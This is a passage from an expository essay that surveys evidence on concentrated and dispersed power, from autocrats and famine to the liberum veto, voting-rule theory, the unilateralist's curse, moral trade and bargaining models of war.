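If a person needs 120 kilograms to survive, the two regions together have enough, but people in the more fertile one starve. Meng and colleagues estimate that this rigid system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16 percent to the political radicalism of local leaders, who took more grain than they had to.

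An official who reported a bad harvest took a risk. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the government's farm policies in a private letter to Mao Zedong, who dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar views. Villagers could not protect themselves either. Peasants elsewhere had kept something back from their rulers by storing grain, hiding food or moving away, but the Chinese state had banned private stores of grain, sometimes searched for hidden food, and stopped people from leaving.

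Meng and colleagues compared provinces under a single government, so their results can't show how many lives an elected government would have saved. They add that more than 60 percent of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, such as China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. These countries were also all dictatorships, so it is hard to separate the effects of central planning from those of unchecked rule. The two are connected, though, because a government that faced elections would have found it much harder to take every farmer's land.

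### Mass killing and repression

In *Death by Government* (1994), the American political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He attributed only about 2 million of these deaths to democracies. Extending Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt, he argued that governments kill more people as their power becomes more absolute.

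Rummel's totals are unreliable. He collected published estimates that varied widely in quality and usually settled on a figure between the highest and the lowest, so an exaggerated estimate could raise the result. In 2004 the historian Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Yugoslavia and found them much too high. Rummel himself raised his estimate for colonial rule from under 1 million to 50 million after he learned more about the Congo. Several of the colonial powers had elected governments at home, so this correction also weakens the contrast between democracies and dictatorships. Because the Soviet Union, China and Nazi Germany account for most of his original total, that total is weak evidence about ordinary dictators.

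In a 2003 study, Barbara Harff examined 126 cases between 1955 and 1997 in which a country went through a civil war or the collapse of its regime. Thirty-five of them led to genocide or to mass killing of political opponents. After she allowed for other causes, autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to respond with such killings, though most of the autocracies did not.

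In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), Christian Davenport used data on 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 to study which parts of democracy reduce repression, such as torture and political imprisonment. Broad participation and competitive elections generally reduced state violence more than checks among officials did, and all of these worked less well during civil wars. Davenport and David Armstrong had earlier found that small steps towards democracy made no noticeable difference to repression until a country was already fairly democratic, so a dictator who allows a weak parliament may not reduce repression.

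These results are some evidence that separate offices can't restrain a government by themselves. But part of the connection between democracy and low repression comes from how researchers measure them. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones pointed out in 2014 that banning opposition parties both lowers a government's democracy score and raises its repression score. They also found that some features of a country's legal system predicted repression well, so courts may matter more than Davenport's results suggest.

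### What happens to growth when a leader dies

Economic growth is easier to measure than repression, but it can also affect who stays in power, since coups are less likely in good times. This makes it hard to tell whether leaders affect growth. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is usually unrelated to the economy. For each country, they compared growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after, and checked whether the change was unusually large.

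Under autocrats, economic growth can depend heavily on who rules. Growth in China averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. In Mozambique it averaged −7.7 percent under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and 2.4 percent after he died. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an average leader with one who is better than about five-sixths of all leaders adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, which would make a country about 23 percent richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. For democratic leaders they detected no effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there was no legislature and no political party.

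But economic growth did not reliably improve after autocrats died. In a 2003 draft, Jones and Olken reported that growth improves substantially after an autocrat's death. In the final version, growth rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points after an autocrat died and fell by 0.5 after a democratic leader died, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Their study therefore supports the claim that unchecked rulers make a country's fortunes depend on one person, but it doesn't show that most such rulers do harm.

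Jones and Olken also tested Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. If power gradually corrupts people, growth should improve more when a long-serving ruler dies than when a newer one does. They found no such pattern. Growth is a crude measure of corruption, and 57 deaths is a small sample, but this is some evidence against the idea that rulers steadily get worse.

### How rarely autocrats raise growth

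In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) looked for autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast or slowly. Their data covered 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Chance alone should put about 2.5 percent of the autocrats in each group. Rizio and Skali found 3.3 percent (about 22 autocrats) in the fast group, which is not clearly more than chance, and 6.8 percent (about 45) in the slow group, which is.

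Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire was one of the unchecked rulers who abused their power. Average income there fell by at least half during his rule, while he built up a fortune of about $5 billion.

This method attributes everything that happened under a ruler to him. A dictator who inherited a civil war therefore counts as a bad one, even if nobody could have done better. To deal with this, Rizio and Skali compared growth before and after each ruler took office. Growth under the apparently good autocrats was no faster than before they arrived, so they may only have been lucky. Growth did fall under the bad ones. The test is imperfect because rulers often seize power at the start of a crisis, but it makes bad luck a less convincing explanation for that fall.

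A third approach is to follow countries that become democratic. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, with 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Countries often become democratic just after a recession, so their economies might have recovered anyway. To account for this, the researchers used three separate methods. They controlled for earlier income, matched new democracies with dictatorships that had been through similar slumps, and used waves of democracy that spread across whole regions for reasons unrelated to any one country's economy. Each method suggested that becoming democratic raised income per person by about 20 to 25 percent after 25 years.

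An extra 20 percent over 25 years is about 0.7 points of growth a year, which is useful but would not make a poor country rich. The true effect may be smaller. Eberhardt showed in a comment on the paper that the result was sensitive to which observations it included. *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (Eberhardt, 2022) then let the effect vary between countries and estimated an average gain of 10 percent. But between 2001 and 2022, more democratic countries grew more slowly on average than less democratic ones.

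### Singapore and other successes

Some autocracies have prospered. Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Income per person there rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to about $12,000 in 1990, not adjusted for inflation. South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under military and one-party rule. China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty since 1978 without holding a competitive national election.

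These cases deserve attention, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the world has 90 autocracies and 90 democracies, and ten countries have an economic miracle, nine of them autocracies. Anyone who studies only the miracles will conclude that growth needs autocracy. But someone about to live under a dictator needs to know how likely a dictatorship is to prosper. Here the chance is only 1 in 10, because 81 of the 90 autocracies had no miracle.

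Successful autocrats have often faced real limits. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu in which an autocracy's economy grows if a powerful group inside the regime can replace a leader who performs badly. Deng Xiaoping, who led China after 1978, had to win the support of other senior officials. Singapore depended on foreign companies that could move their factories elsewhere, so Lee Kuan Yew had good reason to protect property and keep courts honest in business cases. His opponents did not have the same leverage, and the government held one of them, the former member of parliament Chia Thye Poh, for 23 years without trial.

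Good intentions don't distinguish successful rulers from failed ones very well. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that Lee and Deng cared about the public, but he thinks Mao wanted to help the poor too. The difference was that Mao had terrible ideas about how to help them and could force the whole country to try those ideas.

### When elected governments do the abusing

Elected governments have also committed atrocities, usually against people who could not vote. Soon after California became a state in 1850, its legislature paid for militia expeditions that hunted and killed Native Americans. The state's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 by 1870, with disease and hunger causing many of the deaths. In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), Mann argued that settlers who governed themselves often treated native peoples worse than distant imperial officials did. The settlers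 wanted the land, and their politicians needed the settlers' votes.

Dividing power among separate offices does not always prevent abuse. In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the west coast of the United States, most of them American citizens. Congress made it a crime to disobey, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removals. All three branches could have refused, but few of their members wanted to.

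The bargaining argument can explain these cases, since the victims had little that the government needed and no effective veto. But the cases also show that a country can spread power widely among its citizens and still hold unchecked power over everyone else it rules. Congolese villagers faced much the same armed coercion from companies licensed by a republic as from a king's men.

### Local power and the case for a stronger centre

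In the United States, dispersed power protected slavery and then segregation. Southern states insisted on their right to run their own affairs, and about 4 million people were enslaved by 1860. It took a civil war and a stronger national government to free them. Federal troops then protected Black voters until the national government lost interest in the 1870s, when white southerners took back control of the states and excluded Black citizens from politics.

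William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that dividing power between the nation and the states had mainly benefited white southerners who wanted to oppress Black people, and that Americans who disapproved of racism should therefore disapprove of federalism. Southern senators had repeatedly blocked national laws against lynching. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 allowed federal officials to register voters themselves, and the share of eligible Black citizens registered in Mississippi rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent in roughly two years.

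More vetoes do not always mean more freedom. Power was dispersed among the states but concentrated within them, so each southern state had a veto against Washington, while Black people inside the state had none against their governor, sheriff or employer. Madison had seen part of this problem when he warned that a single faction could dominate a small community more easily than a large one.

Riker's conclusion still goes too far. The national government sometimes sided with slaveholders, as in 1850, when Congress passed a law that forced northern officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Several northern states used their own powers to obstruct it. Dividing the country into states also gave people somewhere to go, and about 6 million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. Their votes in northern cities gave national politicians a reason to care about civil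 rights.

When the federal government intervened in the 1960s, the president still had to win elections, persuade Congress and answer to courts. Local tyranny is a good reason to let a higher authority overrule local ones, but it doesn't justify leaving that higher authority unchecked.

### Whether bad rulers cause unchecked power

Most of this evidence compares rulers with different amounts of power, which leaves open the possibility that bad rulers remove the checks on themselves. Some clearly have, including Mobutu, who abolished the elections that might have removed him, and Leopold, who designed the Congo's government to suit himself. *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, a survey by Jones, reports that autocrats appear to change their countries' political institutions as well as economic growth.

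Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) found further evidence that individual leaders, and not just institutions, affect how countries are governed. It compared successful assassinations with failed ones. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. An autocracy was about 13 percentage points more likely to become democratic after an assassin killed its leader than after an attempt failed.

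Ruthless rulers and weak limits can reinforce each other. A ruthless politician weakens the courts, and the weaker courts then let him do what they once would have stopped. Leopold, however, inherited Belgium's constitution instead of choosing it. He wanted more power but couldn't get it, and he governed Belgium tolerably well. Limits can therefore restrain a ruler who would remove them if he could, which is a good reason to put them in place before anyone knows who will rule.

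### What "tends" can predict

Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt, but a tendency is a poor guide to how any one ruler will behave. *Leader Value Added* makes a similar point about Jones and Olken's result, which shows that leaders matter in general but not how much a particular leader contributed. In Rizio and Skali's data, about 90 percent of autocrats had no clear effect on growth, positive or negative, so someone who predicted economic disaster under every new dictator would usually be wrong.

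Easterly and Pennings found in *Shrinking dictators* that average growth during a leader's time in office is mostly uninformative about what that leader contributed, because so much of it depends on other things. People who choose a ruler for a good record may therefore be choosing one who was lucky, even if that record covers ten years.

A tendency is more useful for designing institutions, because institutions have to work under many rulers. Suppose each unchecked ruler has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Accusing any one of them in advance would be unreasonable, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten such rulers is about 40 percent. People insure their houses for the same reason, even though they don't expect a fire this year.

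### Rulers who were limited, afraid and mortal

No ruler in history has had complete power. Even Stalin and Mao needed helpers, feared rivals and eventually died, so any conclusion about a ruler whom machines had freed from those limits is an extrapolation.

Fear of rivals has restrained rulers, though Herd may be right that a ruler without rivals would have less reason for cruelty. After the famine, other Chinese leaders forced a partial retreat from Mao's policies, and he could not ignore them until he had built enough support to purge them a few years later.

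Death has probably done more than anything else to limit the damage unchecked rulers do. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors ordered the release of more than a million prisoners. China began turning towards markets two years after Mao died. A ruler who could live much longer, or hand power to a machine that kept following his instructions, would remove this limit. Jones and Olken found that rulers do not get steadily worse, which is somewhat reassuring, but they could only study reigns of ordinary length.

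The Congo is one of the few cases that show how a ruler treats people who can't threaten him. Leopold lived thousands of miles from his Congolese subjects, who could neither vote him out nor reach his palace. Being safe from them did not make him kind, although he still had a motive to exploit them because he wanted the money from their labour. His rule ended after missionaries, a shipping clerk and foreign governments exposed what he was doing and the Belgian parliament took the colony away. They could do this because they were outside his control, as nobody would be if a ruler's power extended over the whole world.

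## What is gained and lost as more people hold power

Letting more people refuse a ruler's demands helps protect them from abuse, but if everyone can refuse, the state may be unable to act. Poland-Lithuania, then one of the largest states in Europe, came close to this in the seventeenth century, when any deputy in the nobles' parliament could veto its laws. The country no longer existed by the end of the eighteenth century.

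### The liberum veto

The parliament, the Sejm, consisted of the king, a senate and deputies elected by local assemblies of nobles. A law needed the agreement of all three. The nobles regarded one another as equals, and each deputy answered to the assembly that had sent him, so the deputies tried to decide unanimously. For a long time, other deputies usually persuaded or bullied anyone who objected into giving way.

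In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy in the Sejm, the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, refused to let a session run past its time limit, and the other deputies accepted that his objection was enough to end it. In 1669 another deputy ended a session before its time was up. Historians call this power the liberum veto, Latin for "free veto". The laws of each session formed a single package, so a deputy who used the veto cancelled everything the Sejm had agreed in that session, including laws he had supported. In 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had even chosen a speaker.

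The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of those sessions passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of the failures to the veto. The failures became more common over time. *Liberum veto*, an article on the Lithuanian history site ldkistorija.lt, explains that single deputies had once used their veto to make the majority reconsider the interests of the provinces. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, every Sejm but one was dissolved.

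Because of the veto, a foreign government could defeat a law by bribing a single deputy, whereas under majority rule it might have had to bribe dozens. Deputies broke up 28 sessions between 1697 and 1763, and historians blame Russia for 11 of them and Prussia and France for seven each.

The king could not tax or make law by decree, so when the Sejm failed, power passed to regional assemblies and the great landowners who dominated them. Malinowski (2019), in *Economic Consequences of State Failure*, found that the lack of effective law-making also broke up the country's markets. He compared rye prices in different cities, because the gap between two cities' prices should roughly match the cost of trading between them. He estimated that a typical completed session lowered that cost by about a third in the following year, partly by making taxes and measures more uniform. Bad markets do not seem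 to have caused the vetoes, since deputies used the veto whether grain was cheap or expensive, and more often as a king neared the end of his reign.

By the 1760s Poland had fewer than 20,000 soldiers, while Prussia had about 150,000. Russia, Prussia and Austria took almost a third of the country in 1772. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided the rest.

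The veto also has defenders. Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, argues that it kept the peace between religious groups while much of Europe was fighting over religion. He accepts that unanimity made no sense for defence, but doubts that the veto alone destroyed the state. *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* recounts that the American politician John C. Calhoun also admired the veto. He pointed out that Poland's system had lasted for two centuries, including its period of greatest power. Calhoun wanted a similar veto for the southern states, largely to protect slavery.

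The parliaments that approved the partitions in 1773 and 1793 support Roháč's doubts. Both met under special rules that suspended the veto, because a single deputy could otherwise have blocked approval. With Russian troops nearby, his refusal would have embarrassed the occupiers but not stopped them. The veto had done its damage earlier, when Poland still had time to raise taxes and build an army.

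### The two costs of a voting rule

In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many people should have to agree before a group acts. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* argues that a person should consider both the harm she expects from decisions others make against her wishes and the time and effort she expects reaching agreement to take. As more people have to agree, the expected harm falls, while the time and effort rise. Under unanimity the harm disappears, since she can refuse anything that would hurt her. She should choose the rule that makes the combined total of harm, time and effort as low as possible.

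Suppose a town has 100 households. These figures are invented, but they have the shape that Buchanan and Tullock expected:

| Households that must agree | Harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Any 25 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Any 50 | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| Any 75 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| All 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Here the best of the five rules requires 75 households to agree. If the town were deciding whose home to demolish, the possible harm might be twenty times greater. Requiring 75 would then have a total cost of 325, and unanimity would be best at 200. Buchanan and Tullock, who saw nothing special about a simple majority, therefore thought a constitution should have several voting rules, with stricter ones for decisions that could take away people's property or rights.

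Agreement becomes so much harder to reach as a rule approaches unanimity because people become impossible to replace. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock explain that someone who demands too much under a less strict rule risks being left out, since the others can find another partner. Under unanimity they can't, so a person can gain by holding out. If nine signatures had been enough to sell the block of flats, the tenth owner could not have held out for half the gains.

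Dictatorship requires the least time and effort to reach agreement, since only one person decides. Buchanan and Tullock add that if everyone agreed on the common good and officials sincerely pursued it, letting one person make all decisions could be rational. They argue for wider consent because they assume that people have different interests and will use politics to further them.

The theory has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that people choose the rules before they know which side of future disputes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance to a society split into permanent groups, one of which already holds power. Second, as the philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1965, unanimity favours people who like things as they are. For example, a Polish reformer who wanted to pay for an army suffered when other people refused, just as a taxpayer might suffer from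 their decisions.

### When anyone can act alone

The table's first row describes a rule under which any single household can order the whole town to act. Buchanan and Tullock warn against confusing this rule with dictatorship, because it is worse. Suppose any household can have its own street repaired at public expense. A repair costs 1,000, which adds 10 to each household's taxes, and is worth 50 to the household that orders it. Every household therefore orders one, and each pays 1,000 for a repair worth 50. If a selfish commissioner controlled all repairs and mended only his own street, every other household would lose 10.

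The power to block and the power to act alone thus have opposite effects when more people hold them. Suppose each person independently has a 1 percent chance of using the power:

| People with the power | Chance that nobody blocks a proposal | Chance that somebody acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

If 100 people can each block a proposal, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so, it passes about 37 percent of the time. If they can instead each act alone, with the same chance of doing so, somebody acts about 63 percent of the time. A blocked proposal usually leaves things as they were, and its supporters can try again, but someone who releases a virus may do harm that nobody can undo.

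Requiring even a few people to act together makes action much less likely. If any two of the 100 had to agree to act, the chance would fall from 63 percent to about 26 percent. If any five had to agree, it would be about 0.3 percent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, though. If all 100 tend to believe the same rumour, finding five who want to act is not much harder than finding one.

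### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each act alone, one of them can do harm even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose five scientists have each learned how to make a virus more infectious, and each wants to publish only if it would do more good than harm. They estimate the net benefit of publishing at −30, −20, −12, −5 and +4. The average is about −13, so the group thinks publishing would be a mistake, but the fifth scientist publishes because their own estimate is positive. If only one of the five, chosen at random, had made the discovery, the chance of publication would have been one in five.

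The most optimistic person therefore decides, and in a larger group that person is likely to be more badly mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position talk to one another, vote, or treat the others' restraint as evidence that acting is a bad idea. Vetoes create the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic person decides and good proposals fail too often.

Physicists faced such a choice in 1939. Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish experiments suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. Within days, two German chemists wrote to their country's military authorities about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Somebody would probably have published before long, but because Szilard's plan needed everyone to cooperate, one group's refusal was enough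 to end it.

Deferring to the group can also protect wrongdoing. Edmund Morel, the shipping clerk who exposed Leopold's rule in the Congo, would have done great harm if he had stayed silent because his employers did. Deference makes more sense when the others share your goals and have seen the same evidence, and when a mistake would be irreversible. Morel's employers profited from the trade, and if he had been wrong, Leopold could have corrected the mistake by publishing his accounts.

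### A world that one person could destroy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions have been good or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that destroys civilisation by default, and nobody has drawn one yet. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, someone eventually will, unless people become much better at policing individuals and settling disputes between states.

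His best-known example imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out. If just one in ten million of the world's eight billion people wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 800 people, and deterrence would not stop those willing to die.

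Bostrom considers an extreme remedy in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, software would look for signs that someone was building a weapon, and officers would step in. He does not recommend building this system now, and he accepts that it could help a tyrant.

That objection is serious because surveillance this thorough would itself be concentrated power. The soldiers who hesitated in Leipzig, the citizens who have to coordinate against a robber and the clerk who leaks a document all need to act against the authorities' wishes. A government that could detect a plot to build a bomb could detect these acts too. The system might protect people from 800 murderers but leave them with no protection from whoever ran it.

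A less drastic approach is to control the dangerous ingredient, as governments do when they guard enriched uranium without watching everyone at home. But some dangerous inventions may need no rare ingredient. Where control is impossible, a rule could require several independent bodies to approve the opening of any surveillance recording, so that each could block it. Even then, officials who belong to the same party or share the same fear may approve everything. The same dispute arises over AI models that developers publish for anyone to run.

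The hypothesis may also be false. Destruction has so far been harder than it looks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a great deal of money, yet its attempts to spread anthrax failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed over a dozen people. But the cult's failure is weak evidence about technologies not yet invented.

### Trading between moral views

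Besides protecting people, spreading power lets those who disagree about what is right trade with each other, and each can often get most of what they want. The philosopher Toby Ord called this moral trade in a 2015 article of that name. Suppose Clara cares most about animals and Dev cares most about poverty. If Dev stops eating meat, he loses 2 units by his own standards and Clara gains 10 by hers. If Clara gives money to a charity for the poor, she loses 3 and Dev gains 10. If they agree to do both, Clara ends up 7 units better off and Dev 8, although neither has changed the other's mind.

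Some American voters tried something similar in 2000. Supporters of the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, in closely contested states promised to vote for Al Gore if Gore supporters in safe states voted for Nader. Because ballots are secret, nobody could check whether a partner had kept the promise, a commitment problem that moral trade shares with loans to kings.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply the idea to the very distant future in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They doubt that everyone will come to agree on one correct morality, even with superintelligent advisers, and think compromise is a more likely route to an excellent future. For example, people with ordinary moral views might want a pleasant society in our own galaxy, while a small minority might want to create as much happiness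 as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, so both would get nearly everything they wanted.

Compromise can also work when two groups want the same resources. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to make such deals easier to find and enforce. Partly because of these arguments, MacAskill now thinks that if humanity survives, the future will achieve, on average, 5 to 10 percent of its possible value, up from his earlier estimate of under 1 percent.

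Some views leave little room for trade. If two groups both want as much of the universe as possible, but for different purposes, neither has anything it cares less about to offer the other. People with similar values can even gain less from trading than people with very different ones. For example, two groups that both care intensely about worship, but of different gods, may find less to trade with each other than either would with an environmentalist.

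Concentrated power prevents moral trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral view. Concentrated power also leaves everyone outside the group with nothing to offer in a trade. Majority rule can also prevent trade, because a majority may ban something that it mildly dislikes but a minority values enormously. People need to control something of their own in order to trade, and a vote alone does not give them that.

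A generous ruler might give resources to other people's causes without getting anything in return, especially after satisfying his own wants. How much today's billionaires give is only modest evidence for this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return.

### Threats between value systems

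Moral trade lets people gain from each other's convictions, but people can also exploit those convictions with threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat thousands of them unless he pays her. This is extortion, like Ana's threat to burn down Ben's shop.

A few such threats could outweigh a great deal of successful trade. Suppose people spend 99 percent of the world's resources on good things and 1 percent on carrying out threats to cause suffering. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total harm is 100 and the total good is only 99. The same threats would do much less damage on moral views that give less weight to suffering.

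Threats put decent people at a disadvantage, because they have strong convictions to exploit and may refuse to threaten others in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They also say that there is little public research on threats, partly because describing the methods could encourage people to use them. In 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed one defence for AI systems. A system could acquire an extra goal that is harmless to thwart, such as preventing the destruction of a certain useless object. If blackmailers threatened that object instead of people or animals, carrying out the threat would do little damage.

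A single ruler would end extortion between rival groups, which is an advantage of concentrating power. But he could still threaten his subjects, and they could not threaten him back.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Large groups can pay for things that small groups would never buy. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explains this with a simple model in which each person has one unit to spend. A unit spent privately is worth 1 to its owner. A unit spent on something that everyone values slightly, such as preserving a distant wilderness, is worth 0.001 to every person.

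Nobody would pay for the wilderness alone, since that means giving up 1 to gain 0.001. If 100 people agree to pay together, each gives up 1 and gets 0.1. With 1,000 people, each gets back exactly 1, so at least 1,000 must join before the deal pays. With 5,000, each gets 5. In general, if people value a unit of the shared good at *m* private units, the number who join, *N*, must satisfy:

*N* ≥ 1 / *m*

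If one ruler owned all 5,000 units and had the same tastes, he would spend every unit on himself, because each would be worth 1 to him that way and only 0.001 if spent on wilderness. If the same wealth were divided among 5,000 people, the wilderness would be worth buying, even though none of them cares about it more than he does.

The deal still needs enforcement, because anyone who secretly kept their unit would have that unit plus 4.999 from everyone else's contributions. The deal would also fail if it required unanimous agreement and a few people held out for special treatment. More people therefore create more value only if they can make binding agreements without needing everyone to agree.

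### How many holders of power would be best

The same essay estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000, judged only by how good the long-term future would be. That range combines several models.

The shared-goods model implies benefits from spreading power among up to about a million people. Its author guesses that *m* is between one-millionth and 1, and that each tenfold range in between is equally likely. If so, 1,000 people could profitably fund half of such goods, and a million could fund nearly all of them.

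Another model, which the essay credits to MacAskill, concerns rare people who would use most of their resources to do what is truly best. The essay calls them bodhisattvas, after the Buddhist term for someone devoted to helping others. Suppose 1 in 10,000 powerholders is a bodhisattva, another 1 in 10,000 is a rival who wants distant galaxies for something incompatible, and everyone else mainly cares about our own galaxy. The bodhisattvas and rivals then divide the distant galaxies between them, giving up little in return. With 100 powerholders, the bodhisattvas' expected share is about 1 percent, because probably none of the 100 is a bodhisattva. The share rises to about 9 percent with 1,000 powerholders and 43 percent with 10,000, and levels off at 50 percent.

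The number of bodhisattvas is the weakest part of this estimate. The author guesses what share of people have a strong enough commitment, sound reflection and the right starting intuitions, and multiplies the three. The result ranges from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million.

Powerholders may also improve one another's thinking, since equals have less reason to flatter than subordinates do. The author expects most of this benefit to come from having 10 to 100 powerholders instead of one. Having up to about 10,000 could still be worthwhile, because a larger group is more likely to include people who will champion rare but important ideas.

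The danger of people acting alone is a reason to limit how many hold power. If one person in 10,000 to one in 100 million would destroy everything given the chance, adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000. Beyond that, the risk of including such a person outweighs the benefits. The author thinks it rather unlikely that a single person could do so much damage, and gives this model less weight than the others. If no single person could, there would be little reason to stop at 10,000.

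The Forethought essay's results depend heavily on its guesses and on whether large numbers of people can coordinate. Its models assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, but a group that seized power together would probably share a background and many opinions. The models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people get it and the kind of person who tends to win it. The essay suggests that including these factors would probably favour spreading power more widely, and it puts the best number of powerholders above the range the models give.

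The essay's main practical conclusion is that a coup by a tiny group would be worse than a gradual concentration of wealth among many owners. This conclusion is more reliable than the essay's numbers, because going from ten powerholders to 10,000 helps in nearly every version of the models.

Even a million powerholders would be only about one in 8,000 people worldwide. In the models, everyone else's interests matter only to the extent that powerholders choose to act on them. Poland's nobles were a far larger share of their society, perhaps a tenth. They disagreed more than enough to trade, argue and block one another, but their serfs still had to work for them without pay.

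## How rival states bargain over a decisive technology

Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals when they divided Poland. In 1771 Austria and Russia had come close to war over Russian conquests from the Ottoman Empire, and Frederick II of Prussia proposed that all three take Polish land instead. The deal was terrible for the Poles, but it let the three governments avoid fighting one another. Rival states can nearly always find some deal that they would all prefer to war, so it is strange that they ever fight.

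### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

Wars are costly, yet they recur. The political scientist James Fearon called this the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each 10. Each expects to gain 40 from war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

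Writers on war often point out that no world government stops states from attacking each other. Fearon thought this explained why a state can attack but not why it would prefer an attack to a deal. He found two good explanations that don't assume leaders are irrational. One is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own army and its willingness to fight, and it can win a better offer by exaggerating both. Its rival therefore discounts its claims, even true ones, and may offer too little.

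Fearon's other explanation is the same commitment problem that prevents deals between a ruler and his own subjects.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that scholars had paid too much attention to private information as a cause of war. Private information explains long wars badly, because each side knows what the other can do after a few years of fighting. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. It also doesn't fit Britain's decision to fight in 1939 well, since Britain had at first been unsure what Hitler wanted and went to war after becoming more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power could explain several kinds of war, including attacks on a rising rival and fights over territory that would make its owner stronger in the next dispute.

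### When waiting is worse than fighting

In a hypothetical case, states A and B can divide a prize that yields 100 in each of three periods. War reduces each side's payoff by 10 and gives the winner the whole prize from then on. B would have a 0.5 probability of winning a war now, but only 0.1 from the next period on, because A is growing stronger.

If B fights now, it can expect 140 (half of 300, minus 10). If it waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, A will give B only the 10 it could get by fighting (a tenth of the remaining 200, minus 10). Waiting is therefore worth at most 110 to B, so it attacks.

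An equal split in every period would give each side 150, and both would prefer that to war. A would promise it today, but B knows that A could break the promise in the second period, when B would be too weak to do much about it.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size:

| B's chance of winning in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Value to B of fighting now | Most B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
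| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 140 | 190 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 140 | 150 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 140 | 110 |

If B's chance falls to 0.3 before it falls to 0.1, B ends up just as weak, but a deal is possible. B could still expect 50 from a war in the second period, so A would have to keep making concessions. A could avoid war by giving B slightly more than 90 in the first period and 50 in the second.

Greater losses from war would also make the bargain possible. If each side lost 60 by fighting, B would expect only 90 from attacking now, and A could offer B more than that by giving it 95 in the first period and nothing afterwards.

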